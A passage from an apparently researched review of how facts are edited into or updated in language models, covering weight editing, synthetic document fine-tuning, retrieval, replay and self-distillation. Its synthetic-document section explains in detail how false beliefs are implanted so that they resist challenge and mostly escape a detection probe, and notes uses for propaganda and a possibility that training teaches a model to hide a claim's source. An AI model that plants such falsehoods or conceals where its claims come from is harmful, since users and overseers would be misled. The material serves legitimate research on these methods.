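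For single edits, ROME harmed facts about similar subjects far less than fine-tuning did, as expected if the formula cancels much of the overlap. It began to degrade at 32 sequential edits, and by 10,000 it did no better than chance between the two answers. MEMIT kept working, though it lost about 10 points on similar subjects.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If causal tracing is a good guide to where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where it locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at each of nine layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer.

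Tracing hardly predicted how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing located there. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

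Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing helped identify the last token of the subject's name as important, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. They suggest that a model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, the old fact may remain in the weights after an edit, and a different question could still bring it out.

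Wang, Ping and colleagues respond to this finding with *LoKI*, a fine-tuning method that allows the same number of weights to change in every layer. They choose the weights that contribute least to general-knowledge answers, and found that allocating them unevenly across layers made forgetting worse.

### Consequences that do not follow

If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, the league he plays in and probably the country he lives in also change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They built tests from recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects. They included only edits that had worked and only questions based on facts the model had recalled correctly beforehand.

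The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences of an edit. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling. ROME scored about 38% on questions that combined the edit with another fact, and 37.6% on facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same, such as who Prince's mother was.

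ROME's design helps to explain both kinds of failure. The key represents the subject and not the question, so the new value affects every answer about the Eiffel Tower, and only the penalty in the second step protects the tower's other properties. Moving the tower to Rome should also change the best-known landmark in Paris, but Paris has a different key, and the formula uses *C*⁻¹ to keep the edit away from other keys. This is French's trade-off between generalisation and resistance to interference, since confining an edit to one subject also stops its consequences from spreading.

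The cancellation is also incomplete. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, in other words to their overlap.

One way to handle the consequences of an edit is to derive them and edit them too. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules, which suit relations such as siblings and locations. This is harder for popular subjects, which have more facts attached to them. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for popular subjects.

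Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in LLaMA. As with fine-tuned facts, the models reasoned better from a fact in their input than from one in their weights.

### One edit after another

MEMIT applied its 10,000 edits in one batch, but corrections usually arrive over time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time and kept testing the models on earlier edits, similar subjects and ordinary language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review.

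Repeated ROME edits damaged the model in two phases. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, it suddenly lost nearly all the earlier edits and could no longer do those tasks, and new edits stopped working. With MEMIT, GPT-J reached this point after about 1,400 edits.

Gupta and colleagues traced the slow phase to the edited layer drifting away from its original weights while the rest of the model stayed the same, until the later layers could no longer use its output. The sudden collapse under ROME came instead from individual edits that moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The edit that triggered the collapse ruined even a fresh model. MEMIT didn't share this flaw in ROME, but the slow drift affects both methods.

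### Null-space editing

*AlphaEdit* (2024) allows only weight changes that should leave protected facts intact, rather than balancing old facts against new ones. If *K*₀ contains the keys to protect, the null space is the set of directions at right angles to all of them. AlphaEdit multiplies each weight change by a matrix *P* that keeps only the part in the null space. Since *PK*₀ = 0, the outputs for the protected keys shouldn't change, however many edits follow. A separate penalty protects facts added by earlier edits.

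According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), the original tests made several thousand edits in sequence to Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and AlphaEdit's projection improved on MEMIT and two other methods. This is an advance on the collapse seen at about 1,400 edits, although the two results come from different models and set-ups.

The guarantee requires a non-empty null space, and *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that in practice the null space is empty. With enough real keys, every direction is used to some degree, so AlphaEdit has to treat the least-used directions as empty. In the two-entry example, it would treat the second entry as empty and make the edit there. The Louvre, at (1, 0), would be unaffected, but an old subject with the key (1, 0.5) would still receive half of the change. On Llama 3 8B, *BetaEdit* found that this leakage grew with the number of edits and often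 exceeded MEMIT's. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit withstands more edits than competing methods, but that the model's general abilities still eventually collapse.

*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes a successor to AlphaEdit that updates the null space as edits accumulate. It is unclear how much of AlphaEdit's success comes from the projection, because *FisherEdit* (2026) notes that the general penalty on large weight changes, or the threshold for calling a direction empty, could also explain it. Current methods can make several thousand sequential edits under test conditions, but none can guarantee that the next edit will be safe.

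### Testing what the model writes

Many published success rates come from an easier task than answering a question. Suppose an edit should make "Ida Kronholt" the mayor of Velmora. In a common test, called teacher forcing, the program supplies "Ida" and checks whether the model predicts "Kronholt", even if the model would have started its own answer with "Anna". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method scored lower when the model had to write the whole answer, and that the weaker methods' scores fell most. Some researchers have accepted the criticism. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses this kind of free generation as a core test.

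*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models tended to give the new answer even when the question contained "not", and even when the edit was a statement that the answer was *not* true. Editing may therefore create a shortcut from the subject to the target word without changing what the model represents about the subject. The negation test is more informative than completions such as the one about St. Peter's Basilica. That completion goes beyond repeating the target, but a strong association between the tower and Rome could also produce it.

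### Whether an edit has a correct outcome

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that it is often unclear what a successful edit should change. An edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots could mean that both are American, both Canadian or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose. An edit that puts the Space Needle in London also lacks context a person would want, such as who said so and whether someone had moved the building. If a model represents the views of many different writers, there may be no single belief to edit.

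Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world where, for example, someone who attended a school of architecture was likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same sentences so they could calculate exactly how an edit should change the probabilities of related facts. After an edit, the language model's probabilities for those facts consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

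Supporters of editing can best reply that most practical corrections are less strange than moving the Space Needle. A company that changes its head office knows which answer it wants, and Cohen and colleagues could write rules for many of the consequences. Hase and colleagues object that benchmarks mostly turn true answers into false ones, while developers want to fix errors. Earlier work found fixing errors harder. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. But when Gupta and colleagues made edits with questions from the same collection and then asked the edited model to complete a statement, it failed to give the edited answer about 70% of the time.

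### Corrections that suit editing

Editing suits a small batch of corrections in which each fact has one clear answer, concerns a little-known subject and has few consequences, such as a wrong birth date or the new address of a small company. It is quick, and for such facts it damages the model's knowledge of similar subjects much less than plain fine-tuning does. A developer should make the edits together where possible, add the reverse of each fact separately, and check what the model writes freely about the subject, including facts that should not have changed.

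Editing weights is a poor way to keep a model up to date with the news. New facts arrive in sequence, often concern popular subjects, and matter mainly because of their consequences. If Velmora elects a new mayor, an edit can supply her name, but the model may still describe her predecessor's policies as current. Correcting a fact with that many consequences requires either training the model on text that spells them out or including the fact in the model's input.

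## Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, reports and textbook passages that treat a chosen claim as true and spell out its consequences, and the developer trains another model on them. Anthropic researchers described the method in April 2025. Most experiments implant false claims, which make a cleaner test because the model can't have learned them as true in pretraining. The results are the strongest evidence so far that late-stage training can add a fact that behaves like ordinary knowledge.

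### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined the method and tested it on 24 false claims. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They implanted each claim in five steps:

1. **Describe a world.** Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. This settles questions that a bare claim leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year on Earth still last as long?
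2. **Plan the documents.** Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and then think of specific documents of each type.
3. **Write and revise.** Have the model write each document, criticise it and revise it once. Revision helped mainly by making the documents state the claim more directly and agree with one another. Making them more realistic mattered much less.
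4. **Add ordinary text.** Put a short marker at the start of every synthetic document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. **Train.** Have the target model predict the next token, as in pretraining, but leave the marker out of the loss.

The model was usually Llama 3.3 70B, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each claim, it was trained with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents averaged 500 tokens each, for a total of 20 million tokens per claim. Generating that many cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents.

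The claims varied in how believable they were:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
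| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

### Three parts of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. They measured three parts of it.

The first part is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The second part is whether the model maintains the fact when challenged, and the third is whether its internal activity represents the fact the same way it represents true statements.

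The researchers compared synthetic documents with two other methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and they used the most effective one. For weight editing, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, here to judge whether a statement is true.

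| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in tasks, consequences and estimates | Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds |
| Resistance to challenge | Often collapses | Fails | Holds, except for many egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly reads the claim as true | Performs poorly | Mostly reads the claim as true |
| Probe trained to catch implanted claims | Catches them | Catches them | Misses all 5 later events and 3 of 5 earlier ones |

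The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because its formula links a subject to a short answer, which doesn't suit paragraphs of connected claims. Slocum and colleagues tried inserting each claim in many different wordings, but this didn't consistently improve the results.

### Defending a false election result

A prompted model and a trained one behave alike until someone questions the claim, in this case that Kansas voters passed the 2022 amendment by 52% to 48%. Voters actually rejected it. Slocum and colleagues told both models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what they really believed. The prompted model gave the true result, while the trained model repeated the false one. When a second language model argued against that answer over several turns, the trained model defended it by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail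 from the description of the false world.

The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. None of their four ways of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the model's belief in the claims. The model changed its position on a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

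Authoritative evidence worked much better. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the trained models often switched to it. But the original model switched from a true fact to a false one about as readily when the search returned the false account, so the implanted claims were no easier to change this way than much of the model's real knowledge.

One objection is that the model may only be role-playing the belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish role-play from belief, and suggests testing harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to role-play. Slocum and colleagues ran a related test, using scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model instructed to pretend often dropped the false claim, while the trained models kept to it much more often when it was a subtle falsehood or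 concerned an event before the end of the training data. This is evidence against simple pretence, but it doesn't rule out a role that the model keeps up even when the stakes are high.

### Looking for traces of disbelief

The ordinary truth probe was trained on 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. It usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which abandoned their claims under pressure, so this result is weak evidence that a model believes the implanted claim.

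Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to find a difference. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of documents for both, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained the probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. Because some implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. It detected every subtle and egregious falsehood, but missed eight of the ten false events.

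The model may believe a claim even when the probe detects a difference. The probe partly relied on features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model represents some of these claims as less than real. But it also relied on features for what is normal or unsurprising. Words expressing surprise were far more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected the documents' style. Asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one.

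### Inverse cube gravity

Training on egregious claims could change a model's answers without replacing what it already knew. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a passage about gravity, it identified the law as false. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely, models trained on egregious claims often chose the true one.

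Success was partly predictable before training. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false answers. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's 1-to-10 rating of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

Complementary learning systems theory predicts much of this pattern. The claim about the Kansas vote is schema-consistent, because amendments often pass by narrow margins and the false result can take the real one's place in the model's knowledge. The inverse cube law conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites. Even 40,000 documents cover only some of those connections, and the rest still support the inverse square law. Egregious claims also needed more varied material, as the theory suggests. For a claim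 about a false programming convention, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones cut the model's acceptance from 80% to 50%, while acceptance of more plausible claims barely fell.

But an implausible claim isn't always a poor fit. One egregious claim is that New Zealand has a third main island. A country could have three main islands, but the claim contradicts an answer the model is confident about. These experiments can't show whether poor fit or conflict with a confident answer matters more.

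### Why variety matters and warnings do not

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at using the claim in distant inferences. A recipe, an equipment manual and a kitchen safety guide each link the baking temperature to something else the model knows.

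The method takes thousands of documents to teach a baking temperature that a person could learn from one sentence, which fits the theory's account of slow learning.

The apparent reliability of the documents made surprisingly little difference. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none gave similar results. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false made implanting less effective only for the egregious claims. The models could recognise such documents as false when asked, so they either didn't use this ability during training or learned the claims anyway.

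One kind of warning did work. A model trained on conversations that began with an instruction to *pretend* the false claims were true no longer accepted them when tested without the instruction. The researchers suggest that training changed how the model played a role rather than how it normally answered. Overlap between representations might explain this, but plain warnings also set documents apart from ordinary text and had almost no effect.

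### Intrusion and lost distinctions

Training a model on so many documents about one subject makes it bring up that subject in answers to other questions. One implanted claim was that the ALS drug Relyvrio had performed very well in trials and won unanimous support from an expert committee. A model trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy.

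The web pages and the marker are meant to reduce this. The web pages train the model to write about other things, and the marker trains it to predict the subject after a particular cue that ordinary questions don't contain. Together they greatly reduced the intrusions, although the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the web pages also helped, but less than the marker did.

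The spillover was also visible inside a small Qwen model. Slocum and colleagues compared the model's average activity on unrelated web text before and after training, and found that the difference strongly encoded the implanted subject. Palit and colleagues had found a similar shift across all of a model's representations after fine-tuning on narrow data.

Slocum and colleagues measured these intrusions closely but didn't report whether the models forgot other facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) partly addressed that question in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, with a different false claim for each copy. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within the margin of error, but the models lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones.

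To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real. The fictional things included Hogwarts and names the model had never seen, such as the Ondari River. The score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. Thousands of documents that present something unfamiliar as real may teach a model to treat other unfamiliar things as real too. General tests would miss this damage. However, the training description mentions neither web pages nor a marker, so Slocum and colleagues' version might do less harm.

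Facts closer to the implanted claim may also shift. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used linear probes to compare two Llama 3 models. The assessment of control statements, which should have stayed the same, changed in the 3-billion-parameter model but mostly held in the 8-billion-parameter one. Nobody has yet run the most important test of the theory, which would measure whether old facts that overlap more with an implanted one are forgotten more, and compare plausible claims with egregious ones.

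### Facts that models recall but do not act on

Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to use implanted facts. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe experiments at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They trained models, mainly OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens. The models could answer direct questions about a fact, but often failed to use it in tasks where it should have affected their actions.

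This is a milder form of isolation, in which the model's knowledge was evidently still tied to the kinds of situation the documents described. Documents closer to the task helped. When a test involved rewriting TypeScript code, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect, but a document explaining what those regulators require when someone rewrites a TypeScript service was more likely to work.

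Højmark and Scheurer also left out the marker, and in some experiments the web pages, so that the model would recall the fact more readily. But the marker and web pages limit spillover, so developers again face a trade-off between a model that brings up the fact everywhere and one that doesn't use it when it should.

Training a finished chat model on plain documents also caused other problems. In 2% to 10% of its responses, gpt-oss-120b failed to stop and trailed off into random tokens or text resembling web pages. Kimi K2.5 almost never did this. In a discussion of the work, the researchers reported that performance also fell on tests of general knowledge and instruction following. Another team replied that it had avoided any loss in Nemotron 3 120B by doing general mid-training first, then training on the synthetic documents, and finally fine-tuning the model to follow instructions.

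### One model for any claim

Training a new model for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Each training example contained a claim followed by a document that assumed the claim was true, and the model learned to predict only the document. They then tested the model on claims that were not in the training data.

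A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Variety mattered here too, specifically the variety of claims. Adding documents about the same claims helped less. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, the rate rose from 21% with one document per claim to 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500.

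On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model came close to models trained separately on each claim, except when the claims concerned events after its training data ended. Such claims are the easiest to implant in the weights, but this model had no other information about the events and tended to cite the prompt. It was also worse than the separately trained models at maintaining a claim when challenged. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the scores, but it may only have taught the model to hide where it got the claim.

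A test of the model's internal activity gave some evidence that it had accepted the claims. The researchers translated its middle-layer activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false claim, but the trained model processed false claims much as it did true ones.

### Correcting errors and planting them

These results are encouraging for updating a model with true facts. The method works best on plausible facts, and most real updates are plausible. The ordinary probe also suggests that training can replace an old answer as well as add a new one. In the Velmora example, some of the documents could describe the previous mayor's policies as past, a consequence of the change in mayor that a weight edit may miss.

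At 20 million tokens per claim, a thousand separate corrections would require 20 billion tokens of training text, which would cost about $80,000 to generate at the Claude 3.5 Haiku price. The real cost might be much lower, because plausible facts need fewer different documents and related corrections could share them. Slocum and colleagues implanted 40 facts in one small model, far fewer than a month's news contains.

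Another difficulty is that a model writing thousands of documents about a true fact will also invent people, quotations and statistics to fill them. Højmark and Scheurer found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic data. Models readily learn such details. After training on a false claim about financial markets, one of Slocum and colleagues' models cited the invented researcher who supposedly discovered the effect. A developer correcting one error could therefore introduce several others, and labelling the documents as synthetic probably wouldn't help.

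The same properties make it easy to plant falsehoods. Researchers have used the method to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors, and to set traps that reveal whether a model would misbehave in a situation it takes to be real. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic documents to teach models about the values they are intended to have. Someone with access to a model's fine-tuning could just as easily use such documents for propaganda. The experiments don't show how many documents an attacker would have to slip into pretraining, because synthetic documents made up half or more of their training text.

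Future models may become harder to deceive. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to be better at noticing conflicts with what they know, although Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, accepted implanted claims at least as readily as smaller ones. They also found that training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of the implantation method did not protect it. Developers who plant falsehoods also give later models a reason to distrust their training data, which could make honest corrections harder to teach.

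## Keeping new facts outside the weights and moving them in later

Training on thousands of synthetic documents can make a fact durable, but it is slow, and a user who corrects a model wants the next answer to reflect the correction. According to complementary learning systems theory, the brain solves this problem by storing a new memory in a fast-learning system and gradually moving it to a slow-learning one. Researchers have built both the fast store and the gradual transfer for language models, mostly in separate projects.

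### Replay and the proposal for an artificial hippocampus

By 2016 there was much better evidence that the brain transfers memories in this way. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) describes recordings from resting and sleeping rodents. Hippocampal neurons repeat the firing sequence of a recent experience about 20 times faster than it happened, so the brain can replay one event many times in a single sleep. These bursts coincide with changes in neocortical activity, and disrupting them impairs the transfer in rats.

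Replay also lets the brain give an event more weight than its frequency would justify. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one aggressive one needs to learn a lot from the exception. Replay in rodents shows this kind of weighting, since it favours rewarding places. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the weighting can go wrong in post-traumatic stress disorder, where repeated reactivation makes one experience dominate. A developer who trains a model on 40,000 documents about one claim takes a similar risk, as the intrusions about Relyvrio showed.

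In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2020), McClelland, Hill and colleagues proposed giving language models a fast store. They noted that GPT-3 could use a new word from its input but lost the word once the input was cleared, like a patient without a hippocampus. In their design, which they sketched but did not build, the system would compress its state after each scene into a list of numbers and save it in a slot. A later input that resembled part of the scene would bring back the rest. If the system once saw a numbat while reading that numbats eat termites, a new picture of a numbat would retrieve both the name and the diet.

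### Retrieval and the context window

Current models already have a simple fast store in the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Retrieval-augmented generation extends it with an outside collection of documents:

1. An embedding model converts each passage in the collection into a list of numbers.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way.
3. The system multiplies the question's list by each passage's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score.
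4. It puts the highest-scoring passages into the language model's input, along with the question.

Adding a fact takes one new entry and changes no weights, so it can't make the model forget anything.

In 2023 this was clearly the better way to give news to small models. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, used 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that took place after the models' training data ended. They either let the models retrieve passages from Wikipedia or trained them on the same passages:

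| Model | Original | With retrieval | Trained on the passages | Trained on ten paraphrases of each | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval worked less well in the trained models than in the originals, so training may have damaged their ability to use retrieved passages. The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the collection. Methods that generate far more varied training text, such as EntiGraph, have since narrowed the gap between training and retrieval.

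### Uses that nobody practised

Lampinen thinks interference gets too much attention and has studied a different benefit of a fast store. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) begins with maze experiments from the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but rushed to the right places later when they needed food or water. Latent learning means picking up information that is irrelevant to the current task but may help with a future one. The reversal curse is a failure of latent learning.

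The clearest test used 4,096 invented codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with the symbols that encode them. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, while others used the codebook to encode a message. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain pairs out of every message, so the model saw those pairs only in the list. After training, the model could recite the list. It could also encode messages with the unpractised pairs if the list was in its input, but it scored close to zero on those messages without the list.

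The researchers then added an "oracle", a program that always put at least one relevant training document in the model's input, usually among irrelevant ones. With the oracle, the model did very well on both the unpractised pairs and reversals. Supplying only irrelevant documents, or training on larger batches, did not have this effect. But the model first had to learn how to use its context. When the training documents never showed a relation together with its reverse, the model with the oracle got only about 12% of the reversals right. In a maze task, the oracle improved performance, but it was still far from perfect.

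In the original theory, the fast store mainly served to prevent interference. These results suggest that a fast store would be useful even if training the weights did no damage, because a stored episode keeps details that nobody knew would be useful. By contrast, a developer who writes synthetic documents has to guess which consequences of a fact will matter.

### When retrieval finds the wrong passage

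A real retriever has no oracle to identify the right passage, and it can confuse similar passages for much the same reason that overlapping facts interfere in the weights. In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this with sentences that place a person somewhere, such as a lawyer in a park. They searched for a name and checked whether the intended sentence came first. A standard retriever ranked it first 94.1% of the time when one sentence matched the name, 76.3% with two, 58.2% with four and 44.7% with eight. They also tested HippoRAG, a system modelled on the hippocampus that links passages through a graph of the names in them. Its accuracy declined more slowly, at about the rate measured in people.

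These figures probably overstate the problem for current systems. A name shared by eight sentences isn't enough to identify the right one. Users normally ask a whole question, and a practical system can pass several passages to the model. The retrievers also date from 2020 to 2024. Unlike interference in the weights, a failed search leaves the stored passage intact, so a better query can still find it.

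Choosing what to retrieve by similarity of meaning does not always work either. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) gave GPT-2 models a store closer to the 2020 proposal. It saved the model's internal activity at each point in a text along with the next word, and retrieved words had a weight of 25% in the model's final prediction. On a grammar test with rare words, the larger model's accuracy on relative clauses rose from 41% to 70%, still well below its 95% with common words. Retrieving sentences by meaning alone mostly gave no benefit. The sentences that helped shared the test sentence's grammatical structure.

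A model may answer wrongly even when it retrieves the right passage. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a study of commercial fine-tuning services, notes that models don't reliably follow retrieved text, especially when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. Retrieved text also takes up space in the input every time the model needs it. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add that it is unclear how retrieval would help with skills such as coding, where the relevant past experience is hard to look up. These limitations give developers a reason to move some of the stored information into the weights.

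### Replaying old text during the transfer

The simplest way to protect old knowledge during the transfer is replay, which means mixing in some of the old training data. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that models retained a substantial amount of their pretraining knowledge when replay made up as little as 10% of the data. Its theoretical analysis suggests that replay changes the solution that training converges to, as alternating between facts did in the three-input network.

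Replay can also help models learn the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) moved some general web text from the first stage of training to the second, keeping the total number of steps the same. Models then learned as much from the new data as they would have learned without replay from 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. This is surprising if old material pulls the weights in the opposite direction from new material. But the researchers measured how well models predicted text across a whole domain, where general knowledge helps, not whether they recalled arbitrary facts.

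Newer methods select which examples to replay. *When to Review* (2026) adapts the scheduling used in flashcard software and keeps a review record for each example, because random replay spends training on examples the model still remembers. Thede and Chen's *Replay on Demand* (2026) makes old and new examples compete for the same training budget. It prioritizes new examples by how much the model could still learn from them and old examples by how much the model has forgotten. This matched or beat carefully tuned fixed mixtures, and most of the replay went to the sources the model forgot most easily. Similarity-weighted interleaving had the same aim in the small networks, but it predicted forgetting from similarity, whereas *Replay on Demand* measures the forgetting itself.

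Marek and colleagues, whose Llama model replayed its own text, also tested self-generated replay on a tiny transformer. It learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition, one task after another, and the replay eliminated the forgetting. Kumaran and colleagues had considered whether the brain does something similar, with the neocortex producing activity consistent with what it has already learned instead of faithfully replaying old experiences.

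### Distilling a fact out of the context

Replay protects old knowledge but doesn't determine how the model should learn the new fact. One approach uses the model's ability to reason about text in its input. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, run the model in two roles:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is nearly the same model, receives the question along with a worked example or source text.
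3. At each token of the student's answer, the program compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to every possible next token.
4. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Park and colleagues' Self-QA also trained a model on what it could do with the news in its input, but it used answers written in advance. With this teacher, the student writes the answers as it learns (on-policy training), so the teacher can correct the student's own mistakes. The corrections also stay fairly close to what the model would have written. On a tool-use task, the outputs of a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning were nearly twice as far from the original model's outputs as the teacher's were.

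The comparison in the third step can weight each token by the student's probability *s* or by the teacher's probability *t*:

reverse divergence = Σ *s* log(*s*/*t*), forward divergence = Σ *t* log(*t*/*s*)

The theory behind the method calls for the reverse version, but Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the forward one. One possible reason is that the reverse version hardly teaches words the student would almost never write, such as a new name. Suppose the student gives "Ida" a probability of 0.001 as the first name of Velmora's mayor, the teacher gives it 0.9, and both give the rest to "Anna". The forward version then pushes up the score of "Ida" about 100 times as strongly as the reverse version.

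To test new facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, about 200,000 tokens in all, and Qwen 2.5 7B. The indirect questions asked about consequences, such as which countries needed international aid that year:

| Method | Fully correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
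| Distillation from the context | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% |

This is one of the best results for isolation, because the model performed nearly as well as retrieval without needing the article. But Shenfeld and colleagues report results on forgetting only for teaching skills, not for teaching these facts. One model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept each skill, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each one when training moved on. They acknowledge that some loss of earlier abilities remains. *iSDFT* (2026), a later paper, describes the method as a maximum-plasticity choice, because the student has to match the teacher completely.

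The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that uses its context well. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Student models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text. The researchers suppressed this small case of spillover by ignoring the first few tokens in training.

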